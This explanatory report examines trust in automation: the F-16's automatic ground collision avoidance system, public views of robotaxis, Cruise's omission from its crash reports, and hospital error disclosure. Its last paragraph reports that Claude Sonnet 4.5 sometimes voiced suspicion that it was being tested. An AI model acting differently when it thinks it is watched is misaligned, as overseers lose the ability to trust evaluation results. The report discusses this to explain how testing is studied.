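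The software locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map and compares its predicted path with the ground ahead, according to *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* by Niedober, Ho and colleagues. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, which makes the pilot feel five times as heavy as normal.

### Why pilots resisted

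Brill, Rupert and Swanberg (2017) write in *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths* that the system met "fierce resistance" from pilots despite its potential to save their lives. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues suggest several reasons, based on interviews with test pilots. Fighter pilots learn to rely on themselves, and some people in the Air Force believed that flying into the ground "weeds out the weak", so good pilots would not need the system. Nearly all the test pilots knew somebody who had died in such a crash, yet a number of them said the system would help their colleagues and did not mention themselves, much like drivers who think they are safer than average.

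False rumours made it harder for pilots to trust Auto-GCAS. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that the system did not work, although none of the aircraft that had crashed carried it. Some pilots thought they had flown with it when they had used other systems, some with similar names.

But some of the resistance was reasonable. Fighter pilots sometimes fly low on purpose, and an unwanted pull-up could ruin an attack or expose the aircraft to enemy fire. Pilots may also have been right to distrust the first version, begun in 1984, which worked only in a limited range of flight conditions and had no terrain map. It relied on a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly below and cannot detect a mountain ahead.

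Pilots' attitudes were only one cause of the delay. Air Force money for the project ran out by 1996, and the developers had to find a foreign partner, Sweden, to continue. In 2003 the US Secretary of Defense ordered the armed services to halve their accidents, and a study in 2005 and 2006 concluded that fighters could meet this goal only with Auto-GCAS. The Air Force therefore had strong reasons to install it whether or not pilots trusted it.

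### Why warnings were not enough

Many aircraft already had equipment that warned pilots about terrain. Niedober and colleagues credit it with preventing many crashes across aviation, but the 2005–06 study of fighter and attack aircraft found that the rate of ground collisions had not changed despite numerous warning systems. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and a disoriented one may respond wrongly. The equipment also gave so many needless warnings that pilots turned it off.

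Better sensors could not fully solve this problem, because a warning has to give the pilot time to react. Even an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to start a proper recovery reliably, but flight tests showed that pilots consider a recovery premature if it starts more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a full-strength pull-up would still clear the ground.

a warning comes early enough only if t ≥ 2 seconds

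pilots do not find it premature only if t ≤ 1.5 seconds

No value of t meets both conditions, so Niedober and colleagues conclude that no warning system can avoid being a nuisance. An automatic recovery can, because software needs almost no time to react. They assume that an early warning annoys pilots as much as an early takeover does, which is probably true of a loud alarm but less true of a quiet symbol on a display.

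### How test pilots set the limit

The developers and their Swedish partners began flight tests in 1997 to find out when an automatic pull-up would come too early. Pilots flew toward terrain in different conditions, pulled up by hand at the limit of their comfort, and then rated how anxious they had felt at that moment. The rating helped show whether a pilot had pulled up at the intended point, since a pilot who accidentally waited too long would probably report more anxiety than usual.

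Earlier attempts to define a nuisance used height above the ground, but these tests used time. Suppose two aircraft are both 3,000 feet above flat ground, one descending at 100 feet per second and the other at 600. The first would hit the ground in 30 seconds and the second in 5. A height limit would treat them alike, although only the second is in immediate danger.

The tests showed that a recovery had to be "aggressive" as well as "timely". A gentle climb would have to start much earlier to clear the same hill, and pilots would object to the interruption. The developers therefore chose a manoeuvre that used much of the F-16's ability to turn and climb. They also found that one equation could roughly describe when pilots would accept the manoeuvre, with 1.5 seconds as the earliest point.

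That 1.5 seconds also had to cover the system's own errors. The map may be slightly wrong, the navigation equipment may misplace the aircraft, and the aircraft may climb less sharply than the software predicts. If these errors could add up to one second, the software could start the rescue a second early without annoying the pilot. If they could add up to two seconds, starting early enough to be safe could annoy the pilot, and starting later could lead to a crash.

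A pilot who has not pulled up by the 1.5-second limit has probably not noticed the ground. The airline rule about captains who miss two calls works the same way. Suppose pilots make 100,000 low passes and fail to notice the ground on 10 of them. If alert pilots wait past the limit on only one pass, the system will take over 11 times, and 10 of those takeovers will be needed. If the system acted much earlier and took over from alert pilots on 1,000 passes, only about 1% of its takeovers would be needed.

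Test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that Auto-GCAS did not act sooner than they would have. That timing may suit other pilots less well, because test pilots have unusual training and those in the trials knew they were flying toward a hill.

### Avoiding a crash came third

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that the developers ranked three rules for the system. It must do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, must not impede the mission, and must avoid a collision, in that order. Avoiding collisions was the system's purpose, but ranking it last makes sense because pilots might have switched off a system that interfered too often, and then it could not have rescued them.

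The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of ground collision that had happened in the past. At that rate, the system would save 98 of every 100 pilots who would otherwise hit the ground, if all of them left it on. A more cautious version might act early enough to save all 100, but if 5% of pilots found it annoying and switched it off, it would save only 95. This assumes that the pilots who switch it off are as likely to crash as the others.

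The developers designed the software to avoid hitting the ground the way pilots are taught to, by levelling the wings and pulling up hard. The test pilots told Lyons and colleagues that this familiarity made them trust the system more. It let them predict what the aircraft would do even though they could not follow the software's calculations, which partly answers the argument that people cannot anticipate machines.

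### The chevrons on the display

Auto-GCAS gives the pilot very little information, but it does show when it is about to act. Two arrowheads appear at the sides of the head-up display, the glass panel through which a pilot sees flight information while looking outside. They move toward each other as the danger grows and meet when the system takes over. This is operating transparency, and it is close to the gradual feedback that Woods and Sarter wanted.

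Test pilots said the chevrons helped them anticipate a takeover, and some liked having the chance to pull up first. But Koltai and colleagues found a heated dispute over whether the chevrons should be on by default. Pilots who tested the system during development tended to want them off, while those who tested it for operational use wanted them on. Critics feared that pilots would use the chevrons to judge how close they could get to the ground.

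There was some evidence for this fear. Three of the 15 test pilots said that having Auto-GCAS would change how pilots fly, and one reported feeling more comfortable flying lower because of it. This comfort is overtrust if the pilot relies on the system when taking risks it was never meant to cover.

If Auto-GCAS prevents 98% of ground collisions, one in 50 still happens, so pilots would have to get into danger of hitting the ground 50 times as often to bring crashes back to their old level. But the 98% figure comes from past accidents, in which nobody was flying lower because of Auto-GCAS or following the chevrons toward a hillside. The system could prevent a smaller share of crashes if pilots changed how they flew.

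Nobody had measured how the chevrons affected behaviour, so Koltai and colleagues suggested a simulator experiment in which only some pilots would see them. Researchers could then compare how low each group flew.

### What the test pilots thought

Koltai and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots, aged 28 to 65. All had flown with Auto-GCAS, and they had worked with it for a median of two and a half years. Lyons and colleagues concluded from the same interviews that the lack of false alarms was the main reason for the pilots' trust. The system's reliability in tests, the chevrons and the familiar manoeuvre also helped.

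Pilots said they trusted Auto-GCAS more, even before they flew with it, because they thought well of the engineers and managers. They were also more willing to trust a new technology when another pilot presented it than when a manager or engineer did.

The researchers asked pilots to mark their trust in Auto-GCAS against its capability on a graph, for when they first encountered the system and for the time of the study. A diagonal line represented trust that matched capability. The 11 pilots who completed the graph generally started below the line and ended just below it, still slightly cautious. Niedober and colleagues found a similar pattern among the engineers, who described their remaining caution as "healthy skepticism".

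This is encouraging, but it does not prove that the pilots' trust was well calibrated. They marked the capability they thought the system had, so a pilot who greatly overestimated it and trusted it to the same degree would still have been on the line. They also marked their early trust from memory, in some cases years later.

Most pilots were willing to let the system act alone if it then told them what it had done. On a ten-level scale of automation, 64% said the highest level they would accept was seven, at which the computer does the whole job and then has to report back. Above that level, the computer may act without reporting. The pilots with the least experience of Auto-GCAS chose the lowest levels.

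Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that people who helped develop a system may be biased in its favour. Pilots who hated the idea may also have avoided working on it.

### Squadron pilots, stories and rescue videos

Ordinary squadron pilots are a better test, because most had no part in building the system. According to Lachance (2015), in *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*, the Air Force installed Auto-GCAS in September 2014 and then began a four-year study of these pilots' trust in it, with visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. By then the system had already made its first reported rescue, saving an F-16 over Syria.

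*Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* uses a survey of 142 active-duty F-16 pilots, taken shortly after the system was introduced. Pilots who thought the system was useful were much more likely to use it. The survey cannot show which came first, since using the system may also convince a pilot that it is useful. Only about 12% of the pilots had experienced a takeover, so most had to judge the system from training, flights on which it did not take over, and other people's accounts.

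Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed F-16 pilots during the study's first year. Pilots generally received the system well, and the researchers judged their trust appropriate. The system's reliable performance, including the lives it had saved, increased that trust, while healthy scepticism limited it. When something went wrong, pilots tended to blame the hardware. This may explain why faults damaged trust less than the mistakes in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments did, but it could also lead pilots to overlook software faults.

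The researchers had asked about stories and reputation, and were surprised that takeovers did not damage reputations. If this includes the rescued pilot's reputation, it is an important change from the belief that ground crashes weed out weak pilots. A pilot who expects to be mocked after a rescue has a reason to switch the system off. Ho and colleagues also found that the chevrons could change how pilots flew on operations, as some of the test pilots had feared.

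The best-known rescue took place in May 2016, when a student pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out in a hard turn. The F-16 dived until Auto-GCAS rolled it level and began to pull up. The student woke during the recovery and pulled up harder. AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* reported that the Air Force had declassified the cockpit video. That August, the student and the instructor met the people who had tested the system. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) described the incident as the system's fourth confirmed rescue.

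The meeting took place in an auditorium named after Major Aaron George, a test pilot who died with a photographer when their F-16 hit the ground in 2001. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the test squadron's commander said that Auto-GCAS could have saved them, but their aircraft did not have it.

Videos like this probably persuade pilots more than a reliability figure does. Researchers who interviewed more than 160 fighter pilots about a related system, which prevents mid-air collisions, noticed that pilots' trust rose almost immediately after an expert showed them film of a successful test. This observation was informal, and film of a success can also make pilots trust a system too much. Pilots who see only rescues don't learn about needless takeovers or crashes the system could not prevent, so fully open testing would show those too.

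### How many people it has saved

Auto-GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to conference remarks by the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, reported on 2 December in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The total may be out of date, because Lockheed Martin gives the same numbers on a page that describes installations in 2019 and 2020 as still to come. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

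Counting a rescue means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is hard to doubt when the pilot was unconscious, but less certain when the pilot was awake and might have pulled up a moment later. The count also does not measure risk, because it leaves out how many hours the equipped aircraft flew, how many of them still hit the ground and how often the system took over needlessly. It is good evidence that Auto-GCAS saves lives, but it does not test the 98% figure.

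Israel is to install the automatic rescue system on its F-16s, and the US Navy will begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. These decisions show that both militaries value the system, but they don't show whether their pilots trust it.

### How much openness contributed

Openness is only one of many possible reasons pilots came to trust the system. The system also improved greatly between 1984 and 2014, gaining a terrain map, a familiar manoeuvre and a limit that matched pilots' own behaviour. Pilots then gained experience with it and heard about rescues, while younger pilots, who the test pilots said accept automation more easily, replaced older ones. The studies are mostly interviews, and none compared pilots who knew about the tests with similar pilots who did not.

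The Air Force could have separated these causes by giving every squadron the same software but showing the test results and videos to only half of them at first. If the squadrons that saw them had trusted the system more, openness would have been the likely reason. To find out whether their trust was also better calibrated, researchers would have had to ask pilots which situations the system could not handle.

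Test pilots could also change the system, and their test flights led to the 1.5-second limit. A car company that publishes its crash record gives passengers information but no such influence. F-16 pilots are also experts, and Lockheed Martin says they can override the system, so they risk less by trusting it than a passenger without that expertise or control. The case therefore supports involving skilled users in testing more strongly than it supports publishing data for everyone.

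### An aircraft that can fly without its pilot

Trust can vary even among people who have seen all the tests, as it did with a small Canadian aircraft. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 200 hours of its tests from 2021 to 2023. The two-seater could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself while a safety pilot watched from on board or from the ground. Two test pilots and three engineers later looked at cockpit videos and flight data and estimated how much they had trusted the aircraft, from 0 (no trust) to 1 (absolute trust). They also estimated a threshold, the trust they would have needed to leave the system in control at each moment.

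| Phase | Trust needed | How pilots responded |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Very low | Sometimes took over because it drove too gently |
| Take-off | Rising | Kept a hand over the switch that disconnects it |
| Cruise | Fairly steady | Trust grew slowly as it flew well |
| Landing | Highest | Became most demanding |

Pilots sometimes took control for reasons that had little to do with safety. Those who took over on the taxiway were impatient because the system braked and accelerated more gently than they did. Counting how often people take control would therefore overstate their distrust. During take-off, however, a sudden dip of the nose made pilots trust the system less even when it was safe.

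In cruise the system always flew more smoothly and precisely than the test pilot. Yet during tests that deliberately shook the aircraft to measure its stability, pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying themselves. They already knew that the system could control the movements more finely, so better information was unlikely to change their minds. Wang and colleagues suggest that the feeling of control and the physical stress of the motion explain the preference.

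This evidence is weaker than the Auto-GCAS studies. Only five people took part, and five of the paper's seven authors worked for Ribbit, the company developing the system. The participants also estimated their past trust partly from how often they had disconnected the system and how tense they looked on video, so the finding that people intervene when their trust falls below the threshold is partly circular. The pilots' preference for flying the shaking tests by hand does not depend on those estimates, because it concerns what they were willing to do.

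## What openness about tests and accidents does to public trust

The public cannot take part in tests as the Auto-GCAS pilots did, but a published record of tests and accidents might still raise their trust, either by showing that the system is safe or by showing that the company does not hide its failures. Most studies have looked only at the first possibility.

### Telling people the record

People say they would be much more willing to fly without a pilot if pilotless aircraft had a good safety record. Researchers at Kingston University in London surveyed 312 passengers for *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* (2025). While 23% said they would definitely or probably board such an aircraft, 78% said they were likely or highly likely to fly if its safety record were better than that of human-operated aircraft. Of the 15 professional pilots the researchers also questioned,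 nine called transparent safety data from trials essential to accepting pilotless flights, though 12 opposed taking pilots out of the cockpit entirely.

The passengers were not typical of the public, since 93% were aged 18 to 34 and the researchers recruited them online, partly through social media. The question also asked them to imagine a record and believe it. The 55-point rise is therefore probably closer to the most openness could achieve than to the effect of publishing real figures.

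Americans were harder to persuade about robotaxis. In a March 2026 poll of 2,081 consumers by the EV Intelligence Report, a market research group, 53% said they would not ride in one and 26% were not currently considering it. Hawkins reports in *Most people still don’t want anything to do with robotaxis* that when the pollsters told people to assume the technology was "100 percent safe", 42% would still never consider riding and 22% were not currently considering it. The combined share fell from 79% to 64%, a much smaller change than in the Kingston survey.

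The promise itself may explain part of the difference. Nobody has a good reason to believe that any car is 100% safe, but a better safety record than a human's is at least plausible. A third or more of the Americans also said they did not use taxis of any kind and had no plans to, so no safety record would persuade them to ride. Others worry about jobs, and Wali, a researcher quoted by 10News (2026), found that raising awareness alone could not address such fears.

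Smaller safety gains seem to matter to people when the question is more realistic. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* describes a December 2024 survey of 1,000 people in the UK. It found that 3.7% would use an automated car that was slightly less safe than a competent and careful human driver. The share rose to 36.8% if the car was equally safe, 56.5% if it was slightly safer and about three quarters if it was much safer.

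The same survey found that people underestimate, on average, how dangerous human driving is. In 2023, 29,711 people died or suffered serious injuries on UK roads, but the average guess was 11,402. If automated cars reduced the true number to 8,000, that would be a fall of 73%, but to someone who believed the average guess it would look like a fall of only 30%. A company that wants people to understand its crash rate therefore has to publish the rate for human drivers alongside it.

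Experiments that give people different information are better evidence than surveys that ask people to imagine receiving it. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), participants who received information presenting automated driving as low-risk trusted it more than a control group did. When the car later made errors, perceived risk rose less among participants who had received high-risk information than in the control group. The researchers suggest that knowing about risks in advance may reduce the effect of errors. If so, a company that publishes its failures might lose less trust after the next one. But the participants with high-risk information already saw slightly more risk than the control group, so their ratings may have had less room to rise.

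Openness can also reduce trust, as it should when the safety record is poor. The EV Intelligence Report pollsters showed people how the crash record of Tesla's robotaxis compared with Waymo's, and 69% said it made them less likely to consider riding in a Tesla robotaxi. The poll had no comparison group that hadn't seen the data, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Knowing what a driverless car is doesn't tell people how often it crashes, and such general knowledge seems to do little to raise trust. According to JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), 58% of American vehicle owners could correctly identify full automation in 2026, up from 43% in 2024, while the firm's index of confidence stayed at 39 out of 100.

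### Riders and non-riders

People who have ridden in driverless cars are far more comfortable with them than people who have not. Bishop reports that in the Pew survey, 40% of those who had ridden in one would be extremely or very comfortable riding, compared with 5% of those who had not. JD Power (2024) found that 76% of robotaxi riders were confident about riding in a fully automated car. Among people without that experience, the figure was 34% in cities with robotaxis and 20% in the general population.

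People choose whether to ride, so these gaps do not show that riding builds trust. Pew's numbers could arise even if no ride had changed anyone's mind. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 adults, 50 of whom have ridden, Pew's percentages imply that about 20 riders and 48 non-riders would be very comfortable, 68 people in all. If all 68 had felt that way from the start, the same gap would appear as long as 20 of them (29%) and 30 of the other 932 (3%) had tried a ride, which is quite believable.

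Riders also differ from other people in education and age. Batur and Pendyala found that 18.1% of Americans with graduate degrees had ridden in a driverless car, compared with 3.1% of those with some college or an associate degree. The figures were 12.8% for people aged 25 to 44 and 1.1% for those 65 and older. Younger and more educated people were also more comfortable with the cars, and some of them were presumably comfortable with them before they rode.

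An earlier JD Power study found that nearly 60% of both riders and non-riders did not think a robotaxi drove any better than a human. If people had learned from riding that the cars were safer, fewer riders than non-riders should have held this view. Riding may make people comfortable without changing their opinion of how well the car drives.

Comparing cities avoids some of the self-selection, but companies choose where to operate, and residents differ from city to city. Ardary reports that in a Texas poll, 36% of people in Austin considered autonomous vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston. But in Los Angeles County, only 9% of residents thought autonomous vehicles were safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any form of transport in the survey described by MyNewsLA.

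Studies that control who gets experience with automated vehicles, or question the same people before and after, can separate the effect of that experience from self-selection. In *Age and education sensitive interventions for CAV acceptance* (2023), an online experiment with 799 German residents, a simulated ride increased people's intention to use automated cars, particularly among older people. But *Before and after riding*, a study of real rides in autonomous shuttles, found that an unsatisfactory ride could worsen attitudes. Abrupt braking concerned drivers sharing the road more than it concerned passengers or pedestrians.

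A passenger can learn almost nothing about the danger of a crash from a pleasant ride. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, the chance of an injury crash on a five-mile trip is about one in 53,000. In a car ten times as dangerous, it would still be only about one in 5,300. A passenger would almost certainly arrive unhurt in either car, so trust based on a few rides can easily become overtrust. An accurate published record can show the difference between the two cars.

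### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who had stepped into a crossing against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car from Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

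By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) made public. The company's leaders were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. Overnight they had issued a press release about the Nissan that did not mention the dragging, which the employees involved said they had not yet heard about. At 6:45 that morning, senior leaders discussed changing the press release and decided against it, according to notes on the report by the programmer Dan Luu.

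Cruise's staff briefed officials that day by playing a 45-second video that showed the dragging. The staff did not mention the dragging, because they expected the video to "speak for itself" and officials to ask questions. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. In a fourth, the video played properly, and San Francisco's officials noticed the dragging and asked about it. As with the control wheel in Norman's simulator, showing people a fact informed them much less reliably than telling them.

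Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon, but its written report and a follow-up report the next week both left out the dragging. A paralegal submitted the follow-up, and nobody had said that anything needed to be added.

On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, accusing the company of failing to disclose what had happened. Cruise paused its driverless service everywhere and its chief executive resigned, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in September 2024, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (2024). That November, federal prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record to influence an investigation. Cruise admitted doing so and agreed to pay another $500,000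 in return for deferred prosecution. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December.

Accounts of Cruise's motives conflict. Fortune (2024) reported that the law firm Quinn Emanuel had concluded that Cruise did not intentionally deceive regulators, but the federal charge included an intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators, while a company may accept a charge partly to avoid a trial. Sending NHTSA the full video seems inconsistent with a plan to hide the dragging from the agency, but Cruise had little excuse for leaving the dragging out of two written reports.

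Cruise's omission turned a crash that another driver had started into a dispute about the company's honesty. A regulator cannot watch every mile, so it depends on what a company reports, and one false report makes the others less useful. Full disclosure still might not have saved Cruise, because the state also judged its cars unsafe, and General Motors blamed the cost of expanding and growing competition when it withdrew. The case shows how regulators lost trust in the company, but not how much trust the public lost or how much of that loss came from the omission rather than the crash.

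### Hospitals that admit their errors

Companies may fear that admitting mistakes will hurt them more than staying silent. Hospitals feared that admitting theirs would lead to lawsuits. Slotkin argues that healthcare has spent 30 years learning that being safe and feeling safe are different problems. Some of the best-known evidence on disclosure comes from the University of Michigan's hospitals. In 2001 they began investigating errors and telling patients about them. They apologised and offered compensation when the care had been at fault, and defended the care when they believed it had been appropriate.

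*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared claims from before and after the program began.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

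Lawsuits fell by about 65%, and the hospitals' liability costs also fell. The study did not compare them with hospitals that kept their old policy, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so disclosure may not have caused all of the improvement. Still, the results are good evidence that admitting errors does not necessarily lead to a surge in claims.

The hospital results are weaker evidence about trust. A patient who has received an explanation and a payment has less reason to sue, whether or not she would return to the same surgeon. The hospitals were also talking to the people they had harmed, not to a public that knew about the errors only from the news. A driverless car company could fairly easily adopt the same policy towards crash victims, but nobody knows whether that would reassure its other passengers.

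### What companies have to disclose

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies in the United States to report crashes involving automated driving. Under the version of the order that took effect in June 2025, a company has five days to report a crash if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag goes off, or the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Cruise had faced a one-day deadline for its first report.

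NHTSA publishes the crash reports, but they do not include the miles each fleet has driven, so readers cannot calculate a crash rate from them. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold details as confidential business information. In the published reports of Tesla's first robotaxi crashes in Austin in 2025, the descriptions were blacked out. Teoh and colleagues judged each crash by reading the company's description, which they could not have done with reports like those.

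California collects more data. Its Department of Motor Vehicles requires collision reports and has for years collected annual mileage from companies testing automated cars, but not the miles driven in commercial service. The Public Utilities Commission collects some of those miles through quarterly reports on passenger services. In 2025 the Department of Motor Vehicles also proposed regular reports on hard braking and on cars that get stuck in the road, which would capture problems like those during the San Francisco power cut.

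The British government plans to bring the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 fully into force in the second half of 2027. In the meantime, companies can apply for permits to run pilot passenger services. The act requires the government to monitor how automated vehicles perform and publish an annual report. It also lets inspectors investigate incidents and makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information or give false information. Later regulations will set much of the detail about what companies must report. British passengers may therefore learn about safety mainly from the government's annual report. Americans can read individual crash reports, but often lack the mileage figures needed to interpret them.

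Waymo goes further than federal rules require by publishing its mileage, crash data and the method behind its comparisons with human drivers. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, blames public fear partly on the lack of accessible, comparable and independent safety data.

In the Texas poll, commissioned by a campaign group called Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States, between 80% and 83% of people supported making companies report all collisions to the government. Federal rules already required most of those reports, yet no more than 36% of people in any of the three cities considered the vehicles safe. Reporting alone is evidently not enough to make people trust the cars, perhaps because few people read the reports.

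### How a true record can mislead

A company can mislead people without publishing anything false. A few hours after the crash, Cruise's chief executive cut a four-second clip from the car's video, showing only the Nissan hitting the woman. The footage was genuine, but the clip would have given viewers the wrong idea of how she came to be under a Cruise car. Cruise did show journalists a longer video, which stopped just before the Cruise car reached her.

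Raw crash counts can make a system look more dangerous than it is. Only 159 of the 1,692 records in Teoh and colleagues' study passed their test of what a person might report to the police, so a headline citing the full number would exaggerate the problem about tenfold. Raw counts also tend to make a company that reports every scrape look worse than one that reports only what it must.

More driving also raises the number of crashes. The Autopian gives the example of automated cars that are 20% safer than human drivers but increase total driving by 30%. Total crashes would then rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04), even though each mile would be safer. A passenger deciding how to get home needs the rate per mile, while a city trying to reduce emergency room visits should also consider the total.

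The philosopher Onora O'Neill questioned whether openness builds trust in *A Question of Trust* (2002), her Reith Lectures for the BBC. She observed that trust seemed to have declined even as institutions became more open. Openness ends secrecy, she argued, but deception is what damages trust, and people can deceive others in public documents. Officials who know that everything they write will be published may also become more evasive. People can judge whom to trust only if they have some way to check what others tell them.

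Cruise illustrates O'Neill's distinction, because NHTSA got both the complete video and the false report within about an hour of each other. Disclosure is still useful despite her objection. Few passengers could check Waymo's crash rate, even with all the data, but specialists can check it for them. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did so, it found that Austin was the only one of four cities where Waymo had more police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, an exception hidden by the average, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The Austin result probably rests on few miles, since Waymo did not open its service there to the public until 2025 and the data end in 2024. The check was also not fully independent, because the institute had to use Waymo's own mileage.

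It is less clear whether independent checking makes the public more trusting. The closest evidence comes from *Age Differences in the Influence of the Source and Content*, which uses answers from 2,155 American adults in April 2020. Each participant rated how safe automated cars seemed in 20 imaginary situations. In each situation, eight sources, such as crash rates, government declarations and company statements, gave favourable, unfavourable or no information about the cars' safety. The sources often conflicted, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the ratings.

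Declarations from state and local governments influenced people's ratings most, and those from the federal government came third. Crash rates and near-miss rates also affected the ratings. Younger adults gave more weight than older ones to favourable statements from the companies. Yet when asked to rank the sources, people placed the federal government fifth and state and local governments sixth. People may therefore be poor judges of what would persuade them, and a regulator's approval could matter more than polls suggest. But the study did not test whether people distinguish a regulator that has checked a company's data from one that only repeats it.

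Even a careful outside check is harder to interpret when the system may recognise the test, as some AI models do. The AI company Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's safety tests, that the model sometimes voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Good behaviour in those tests is therefore weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere, although the report does not prove that the suspicion improved its behaviour. Learner drivers also know when an examiner is in the car, which is one reason to give more weight to a record from ordinary roads.
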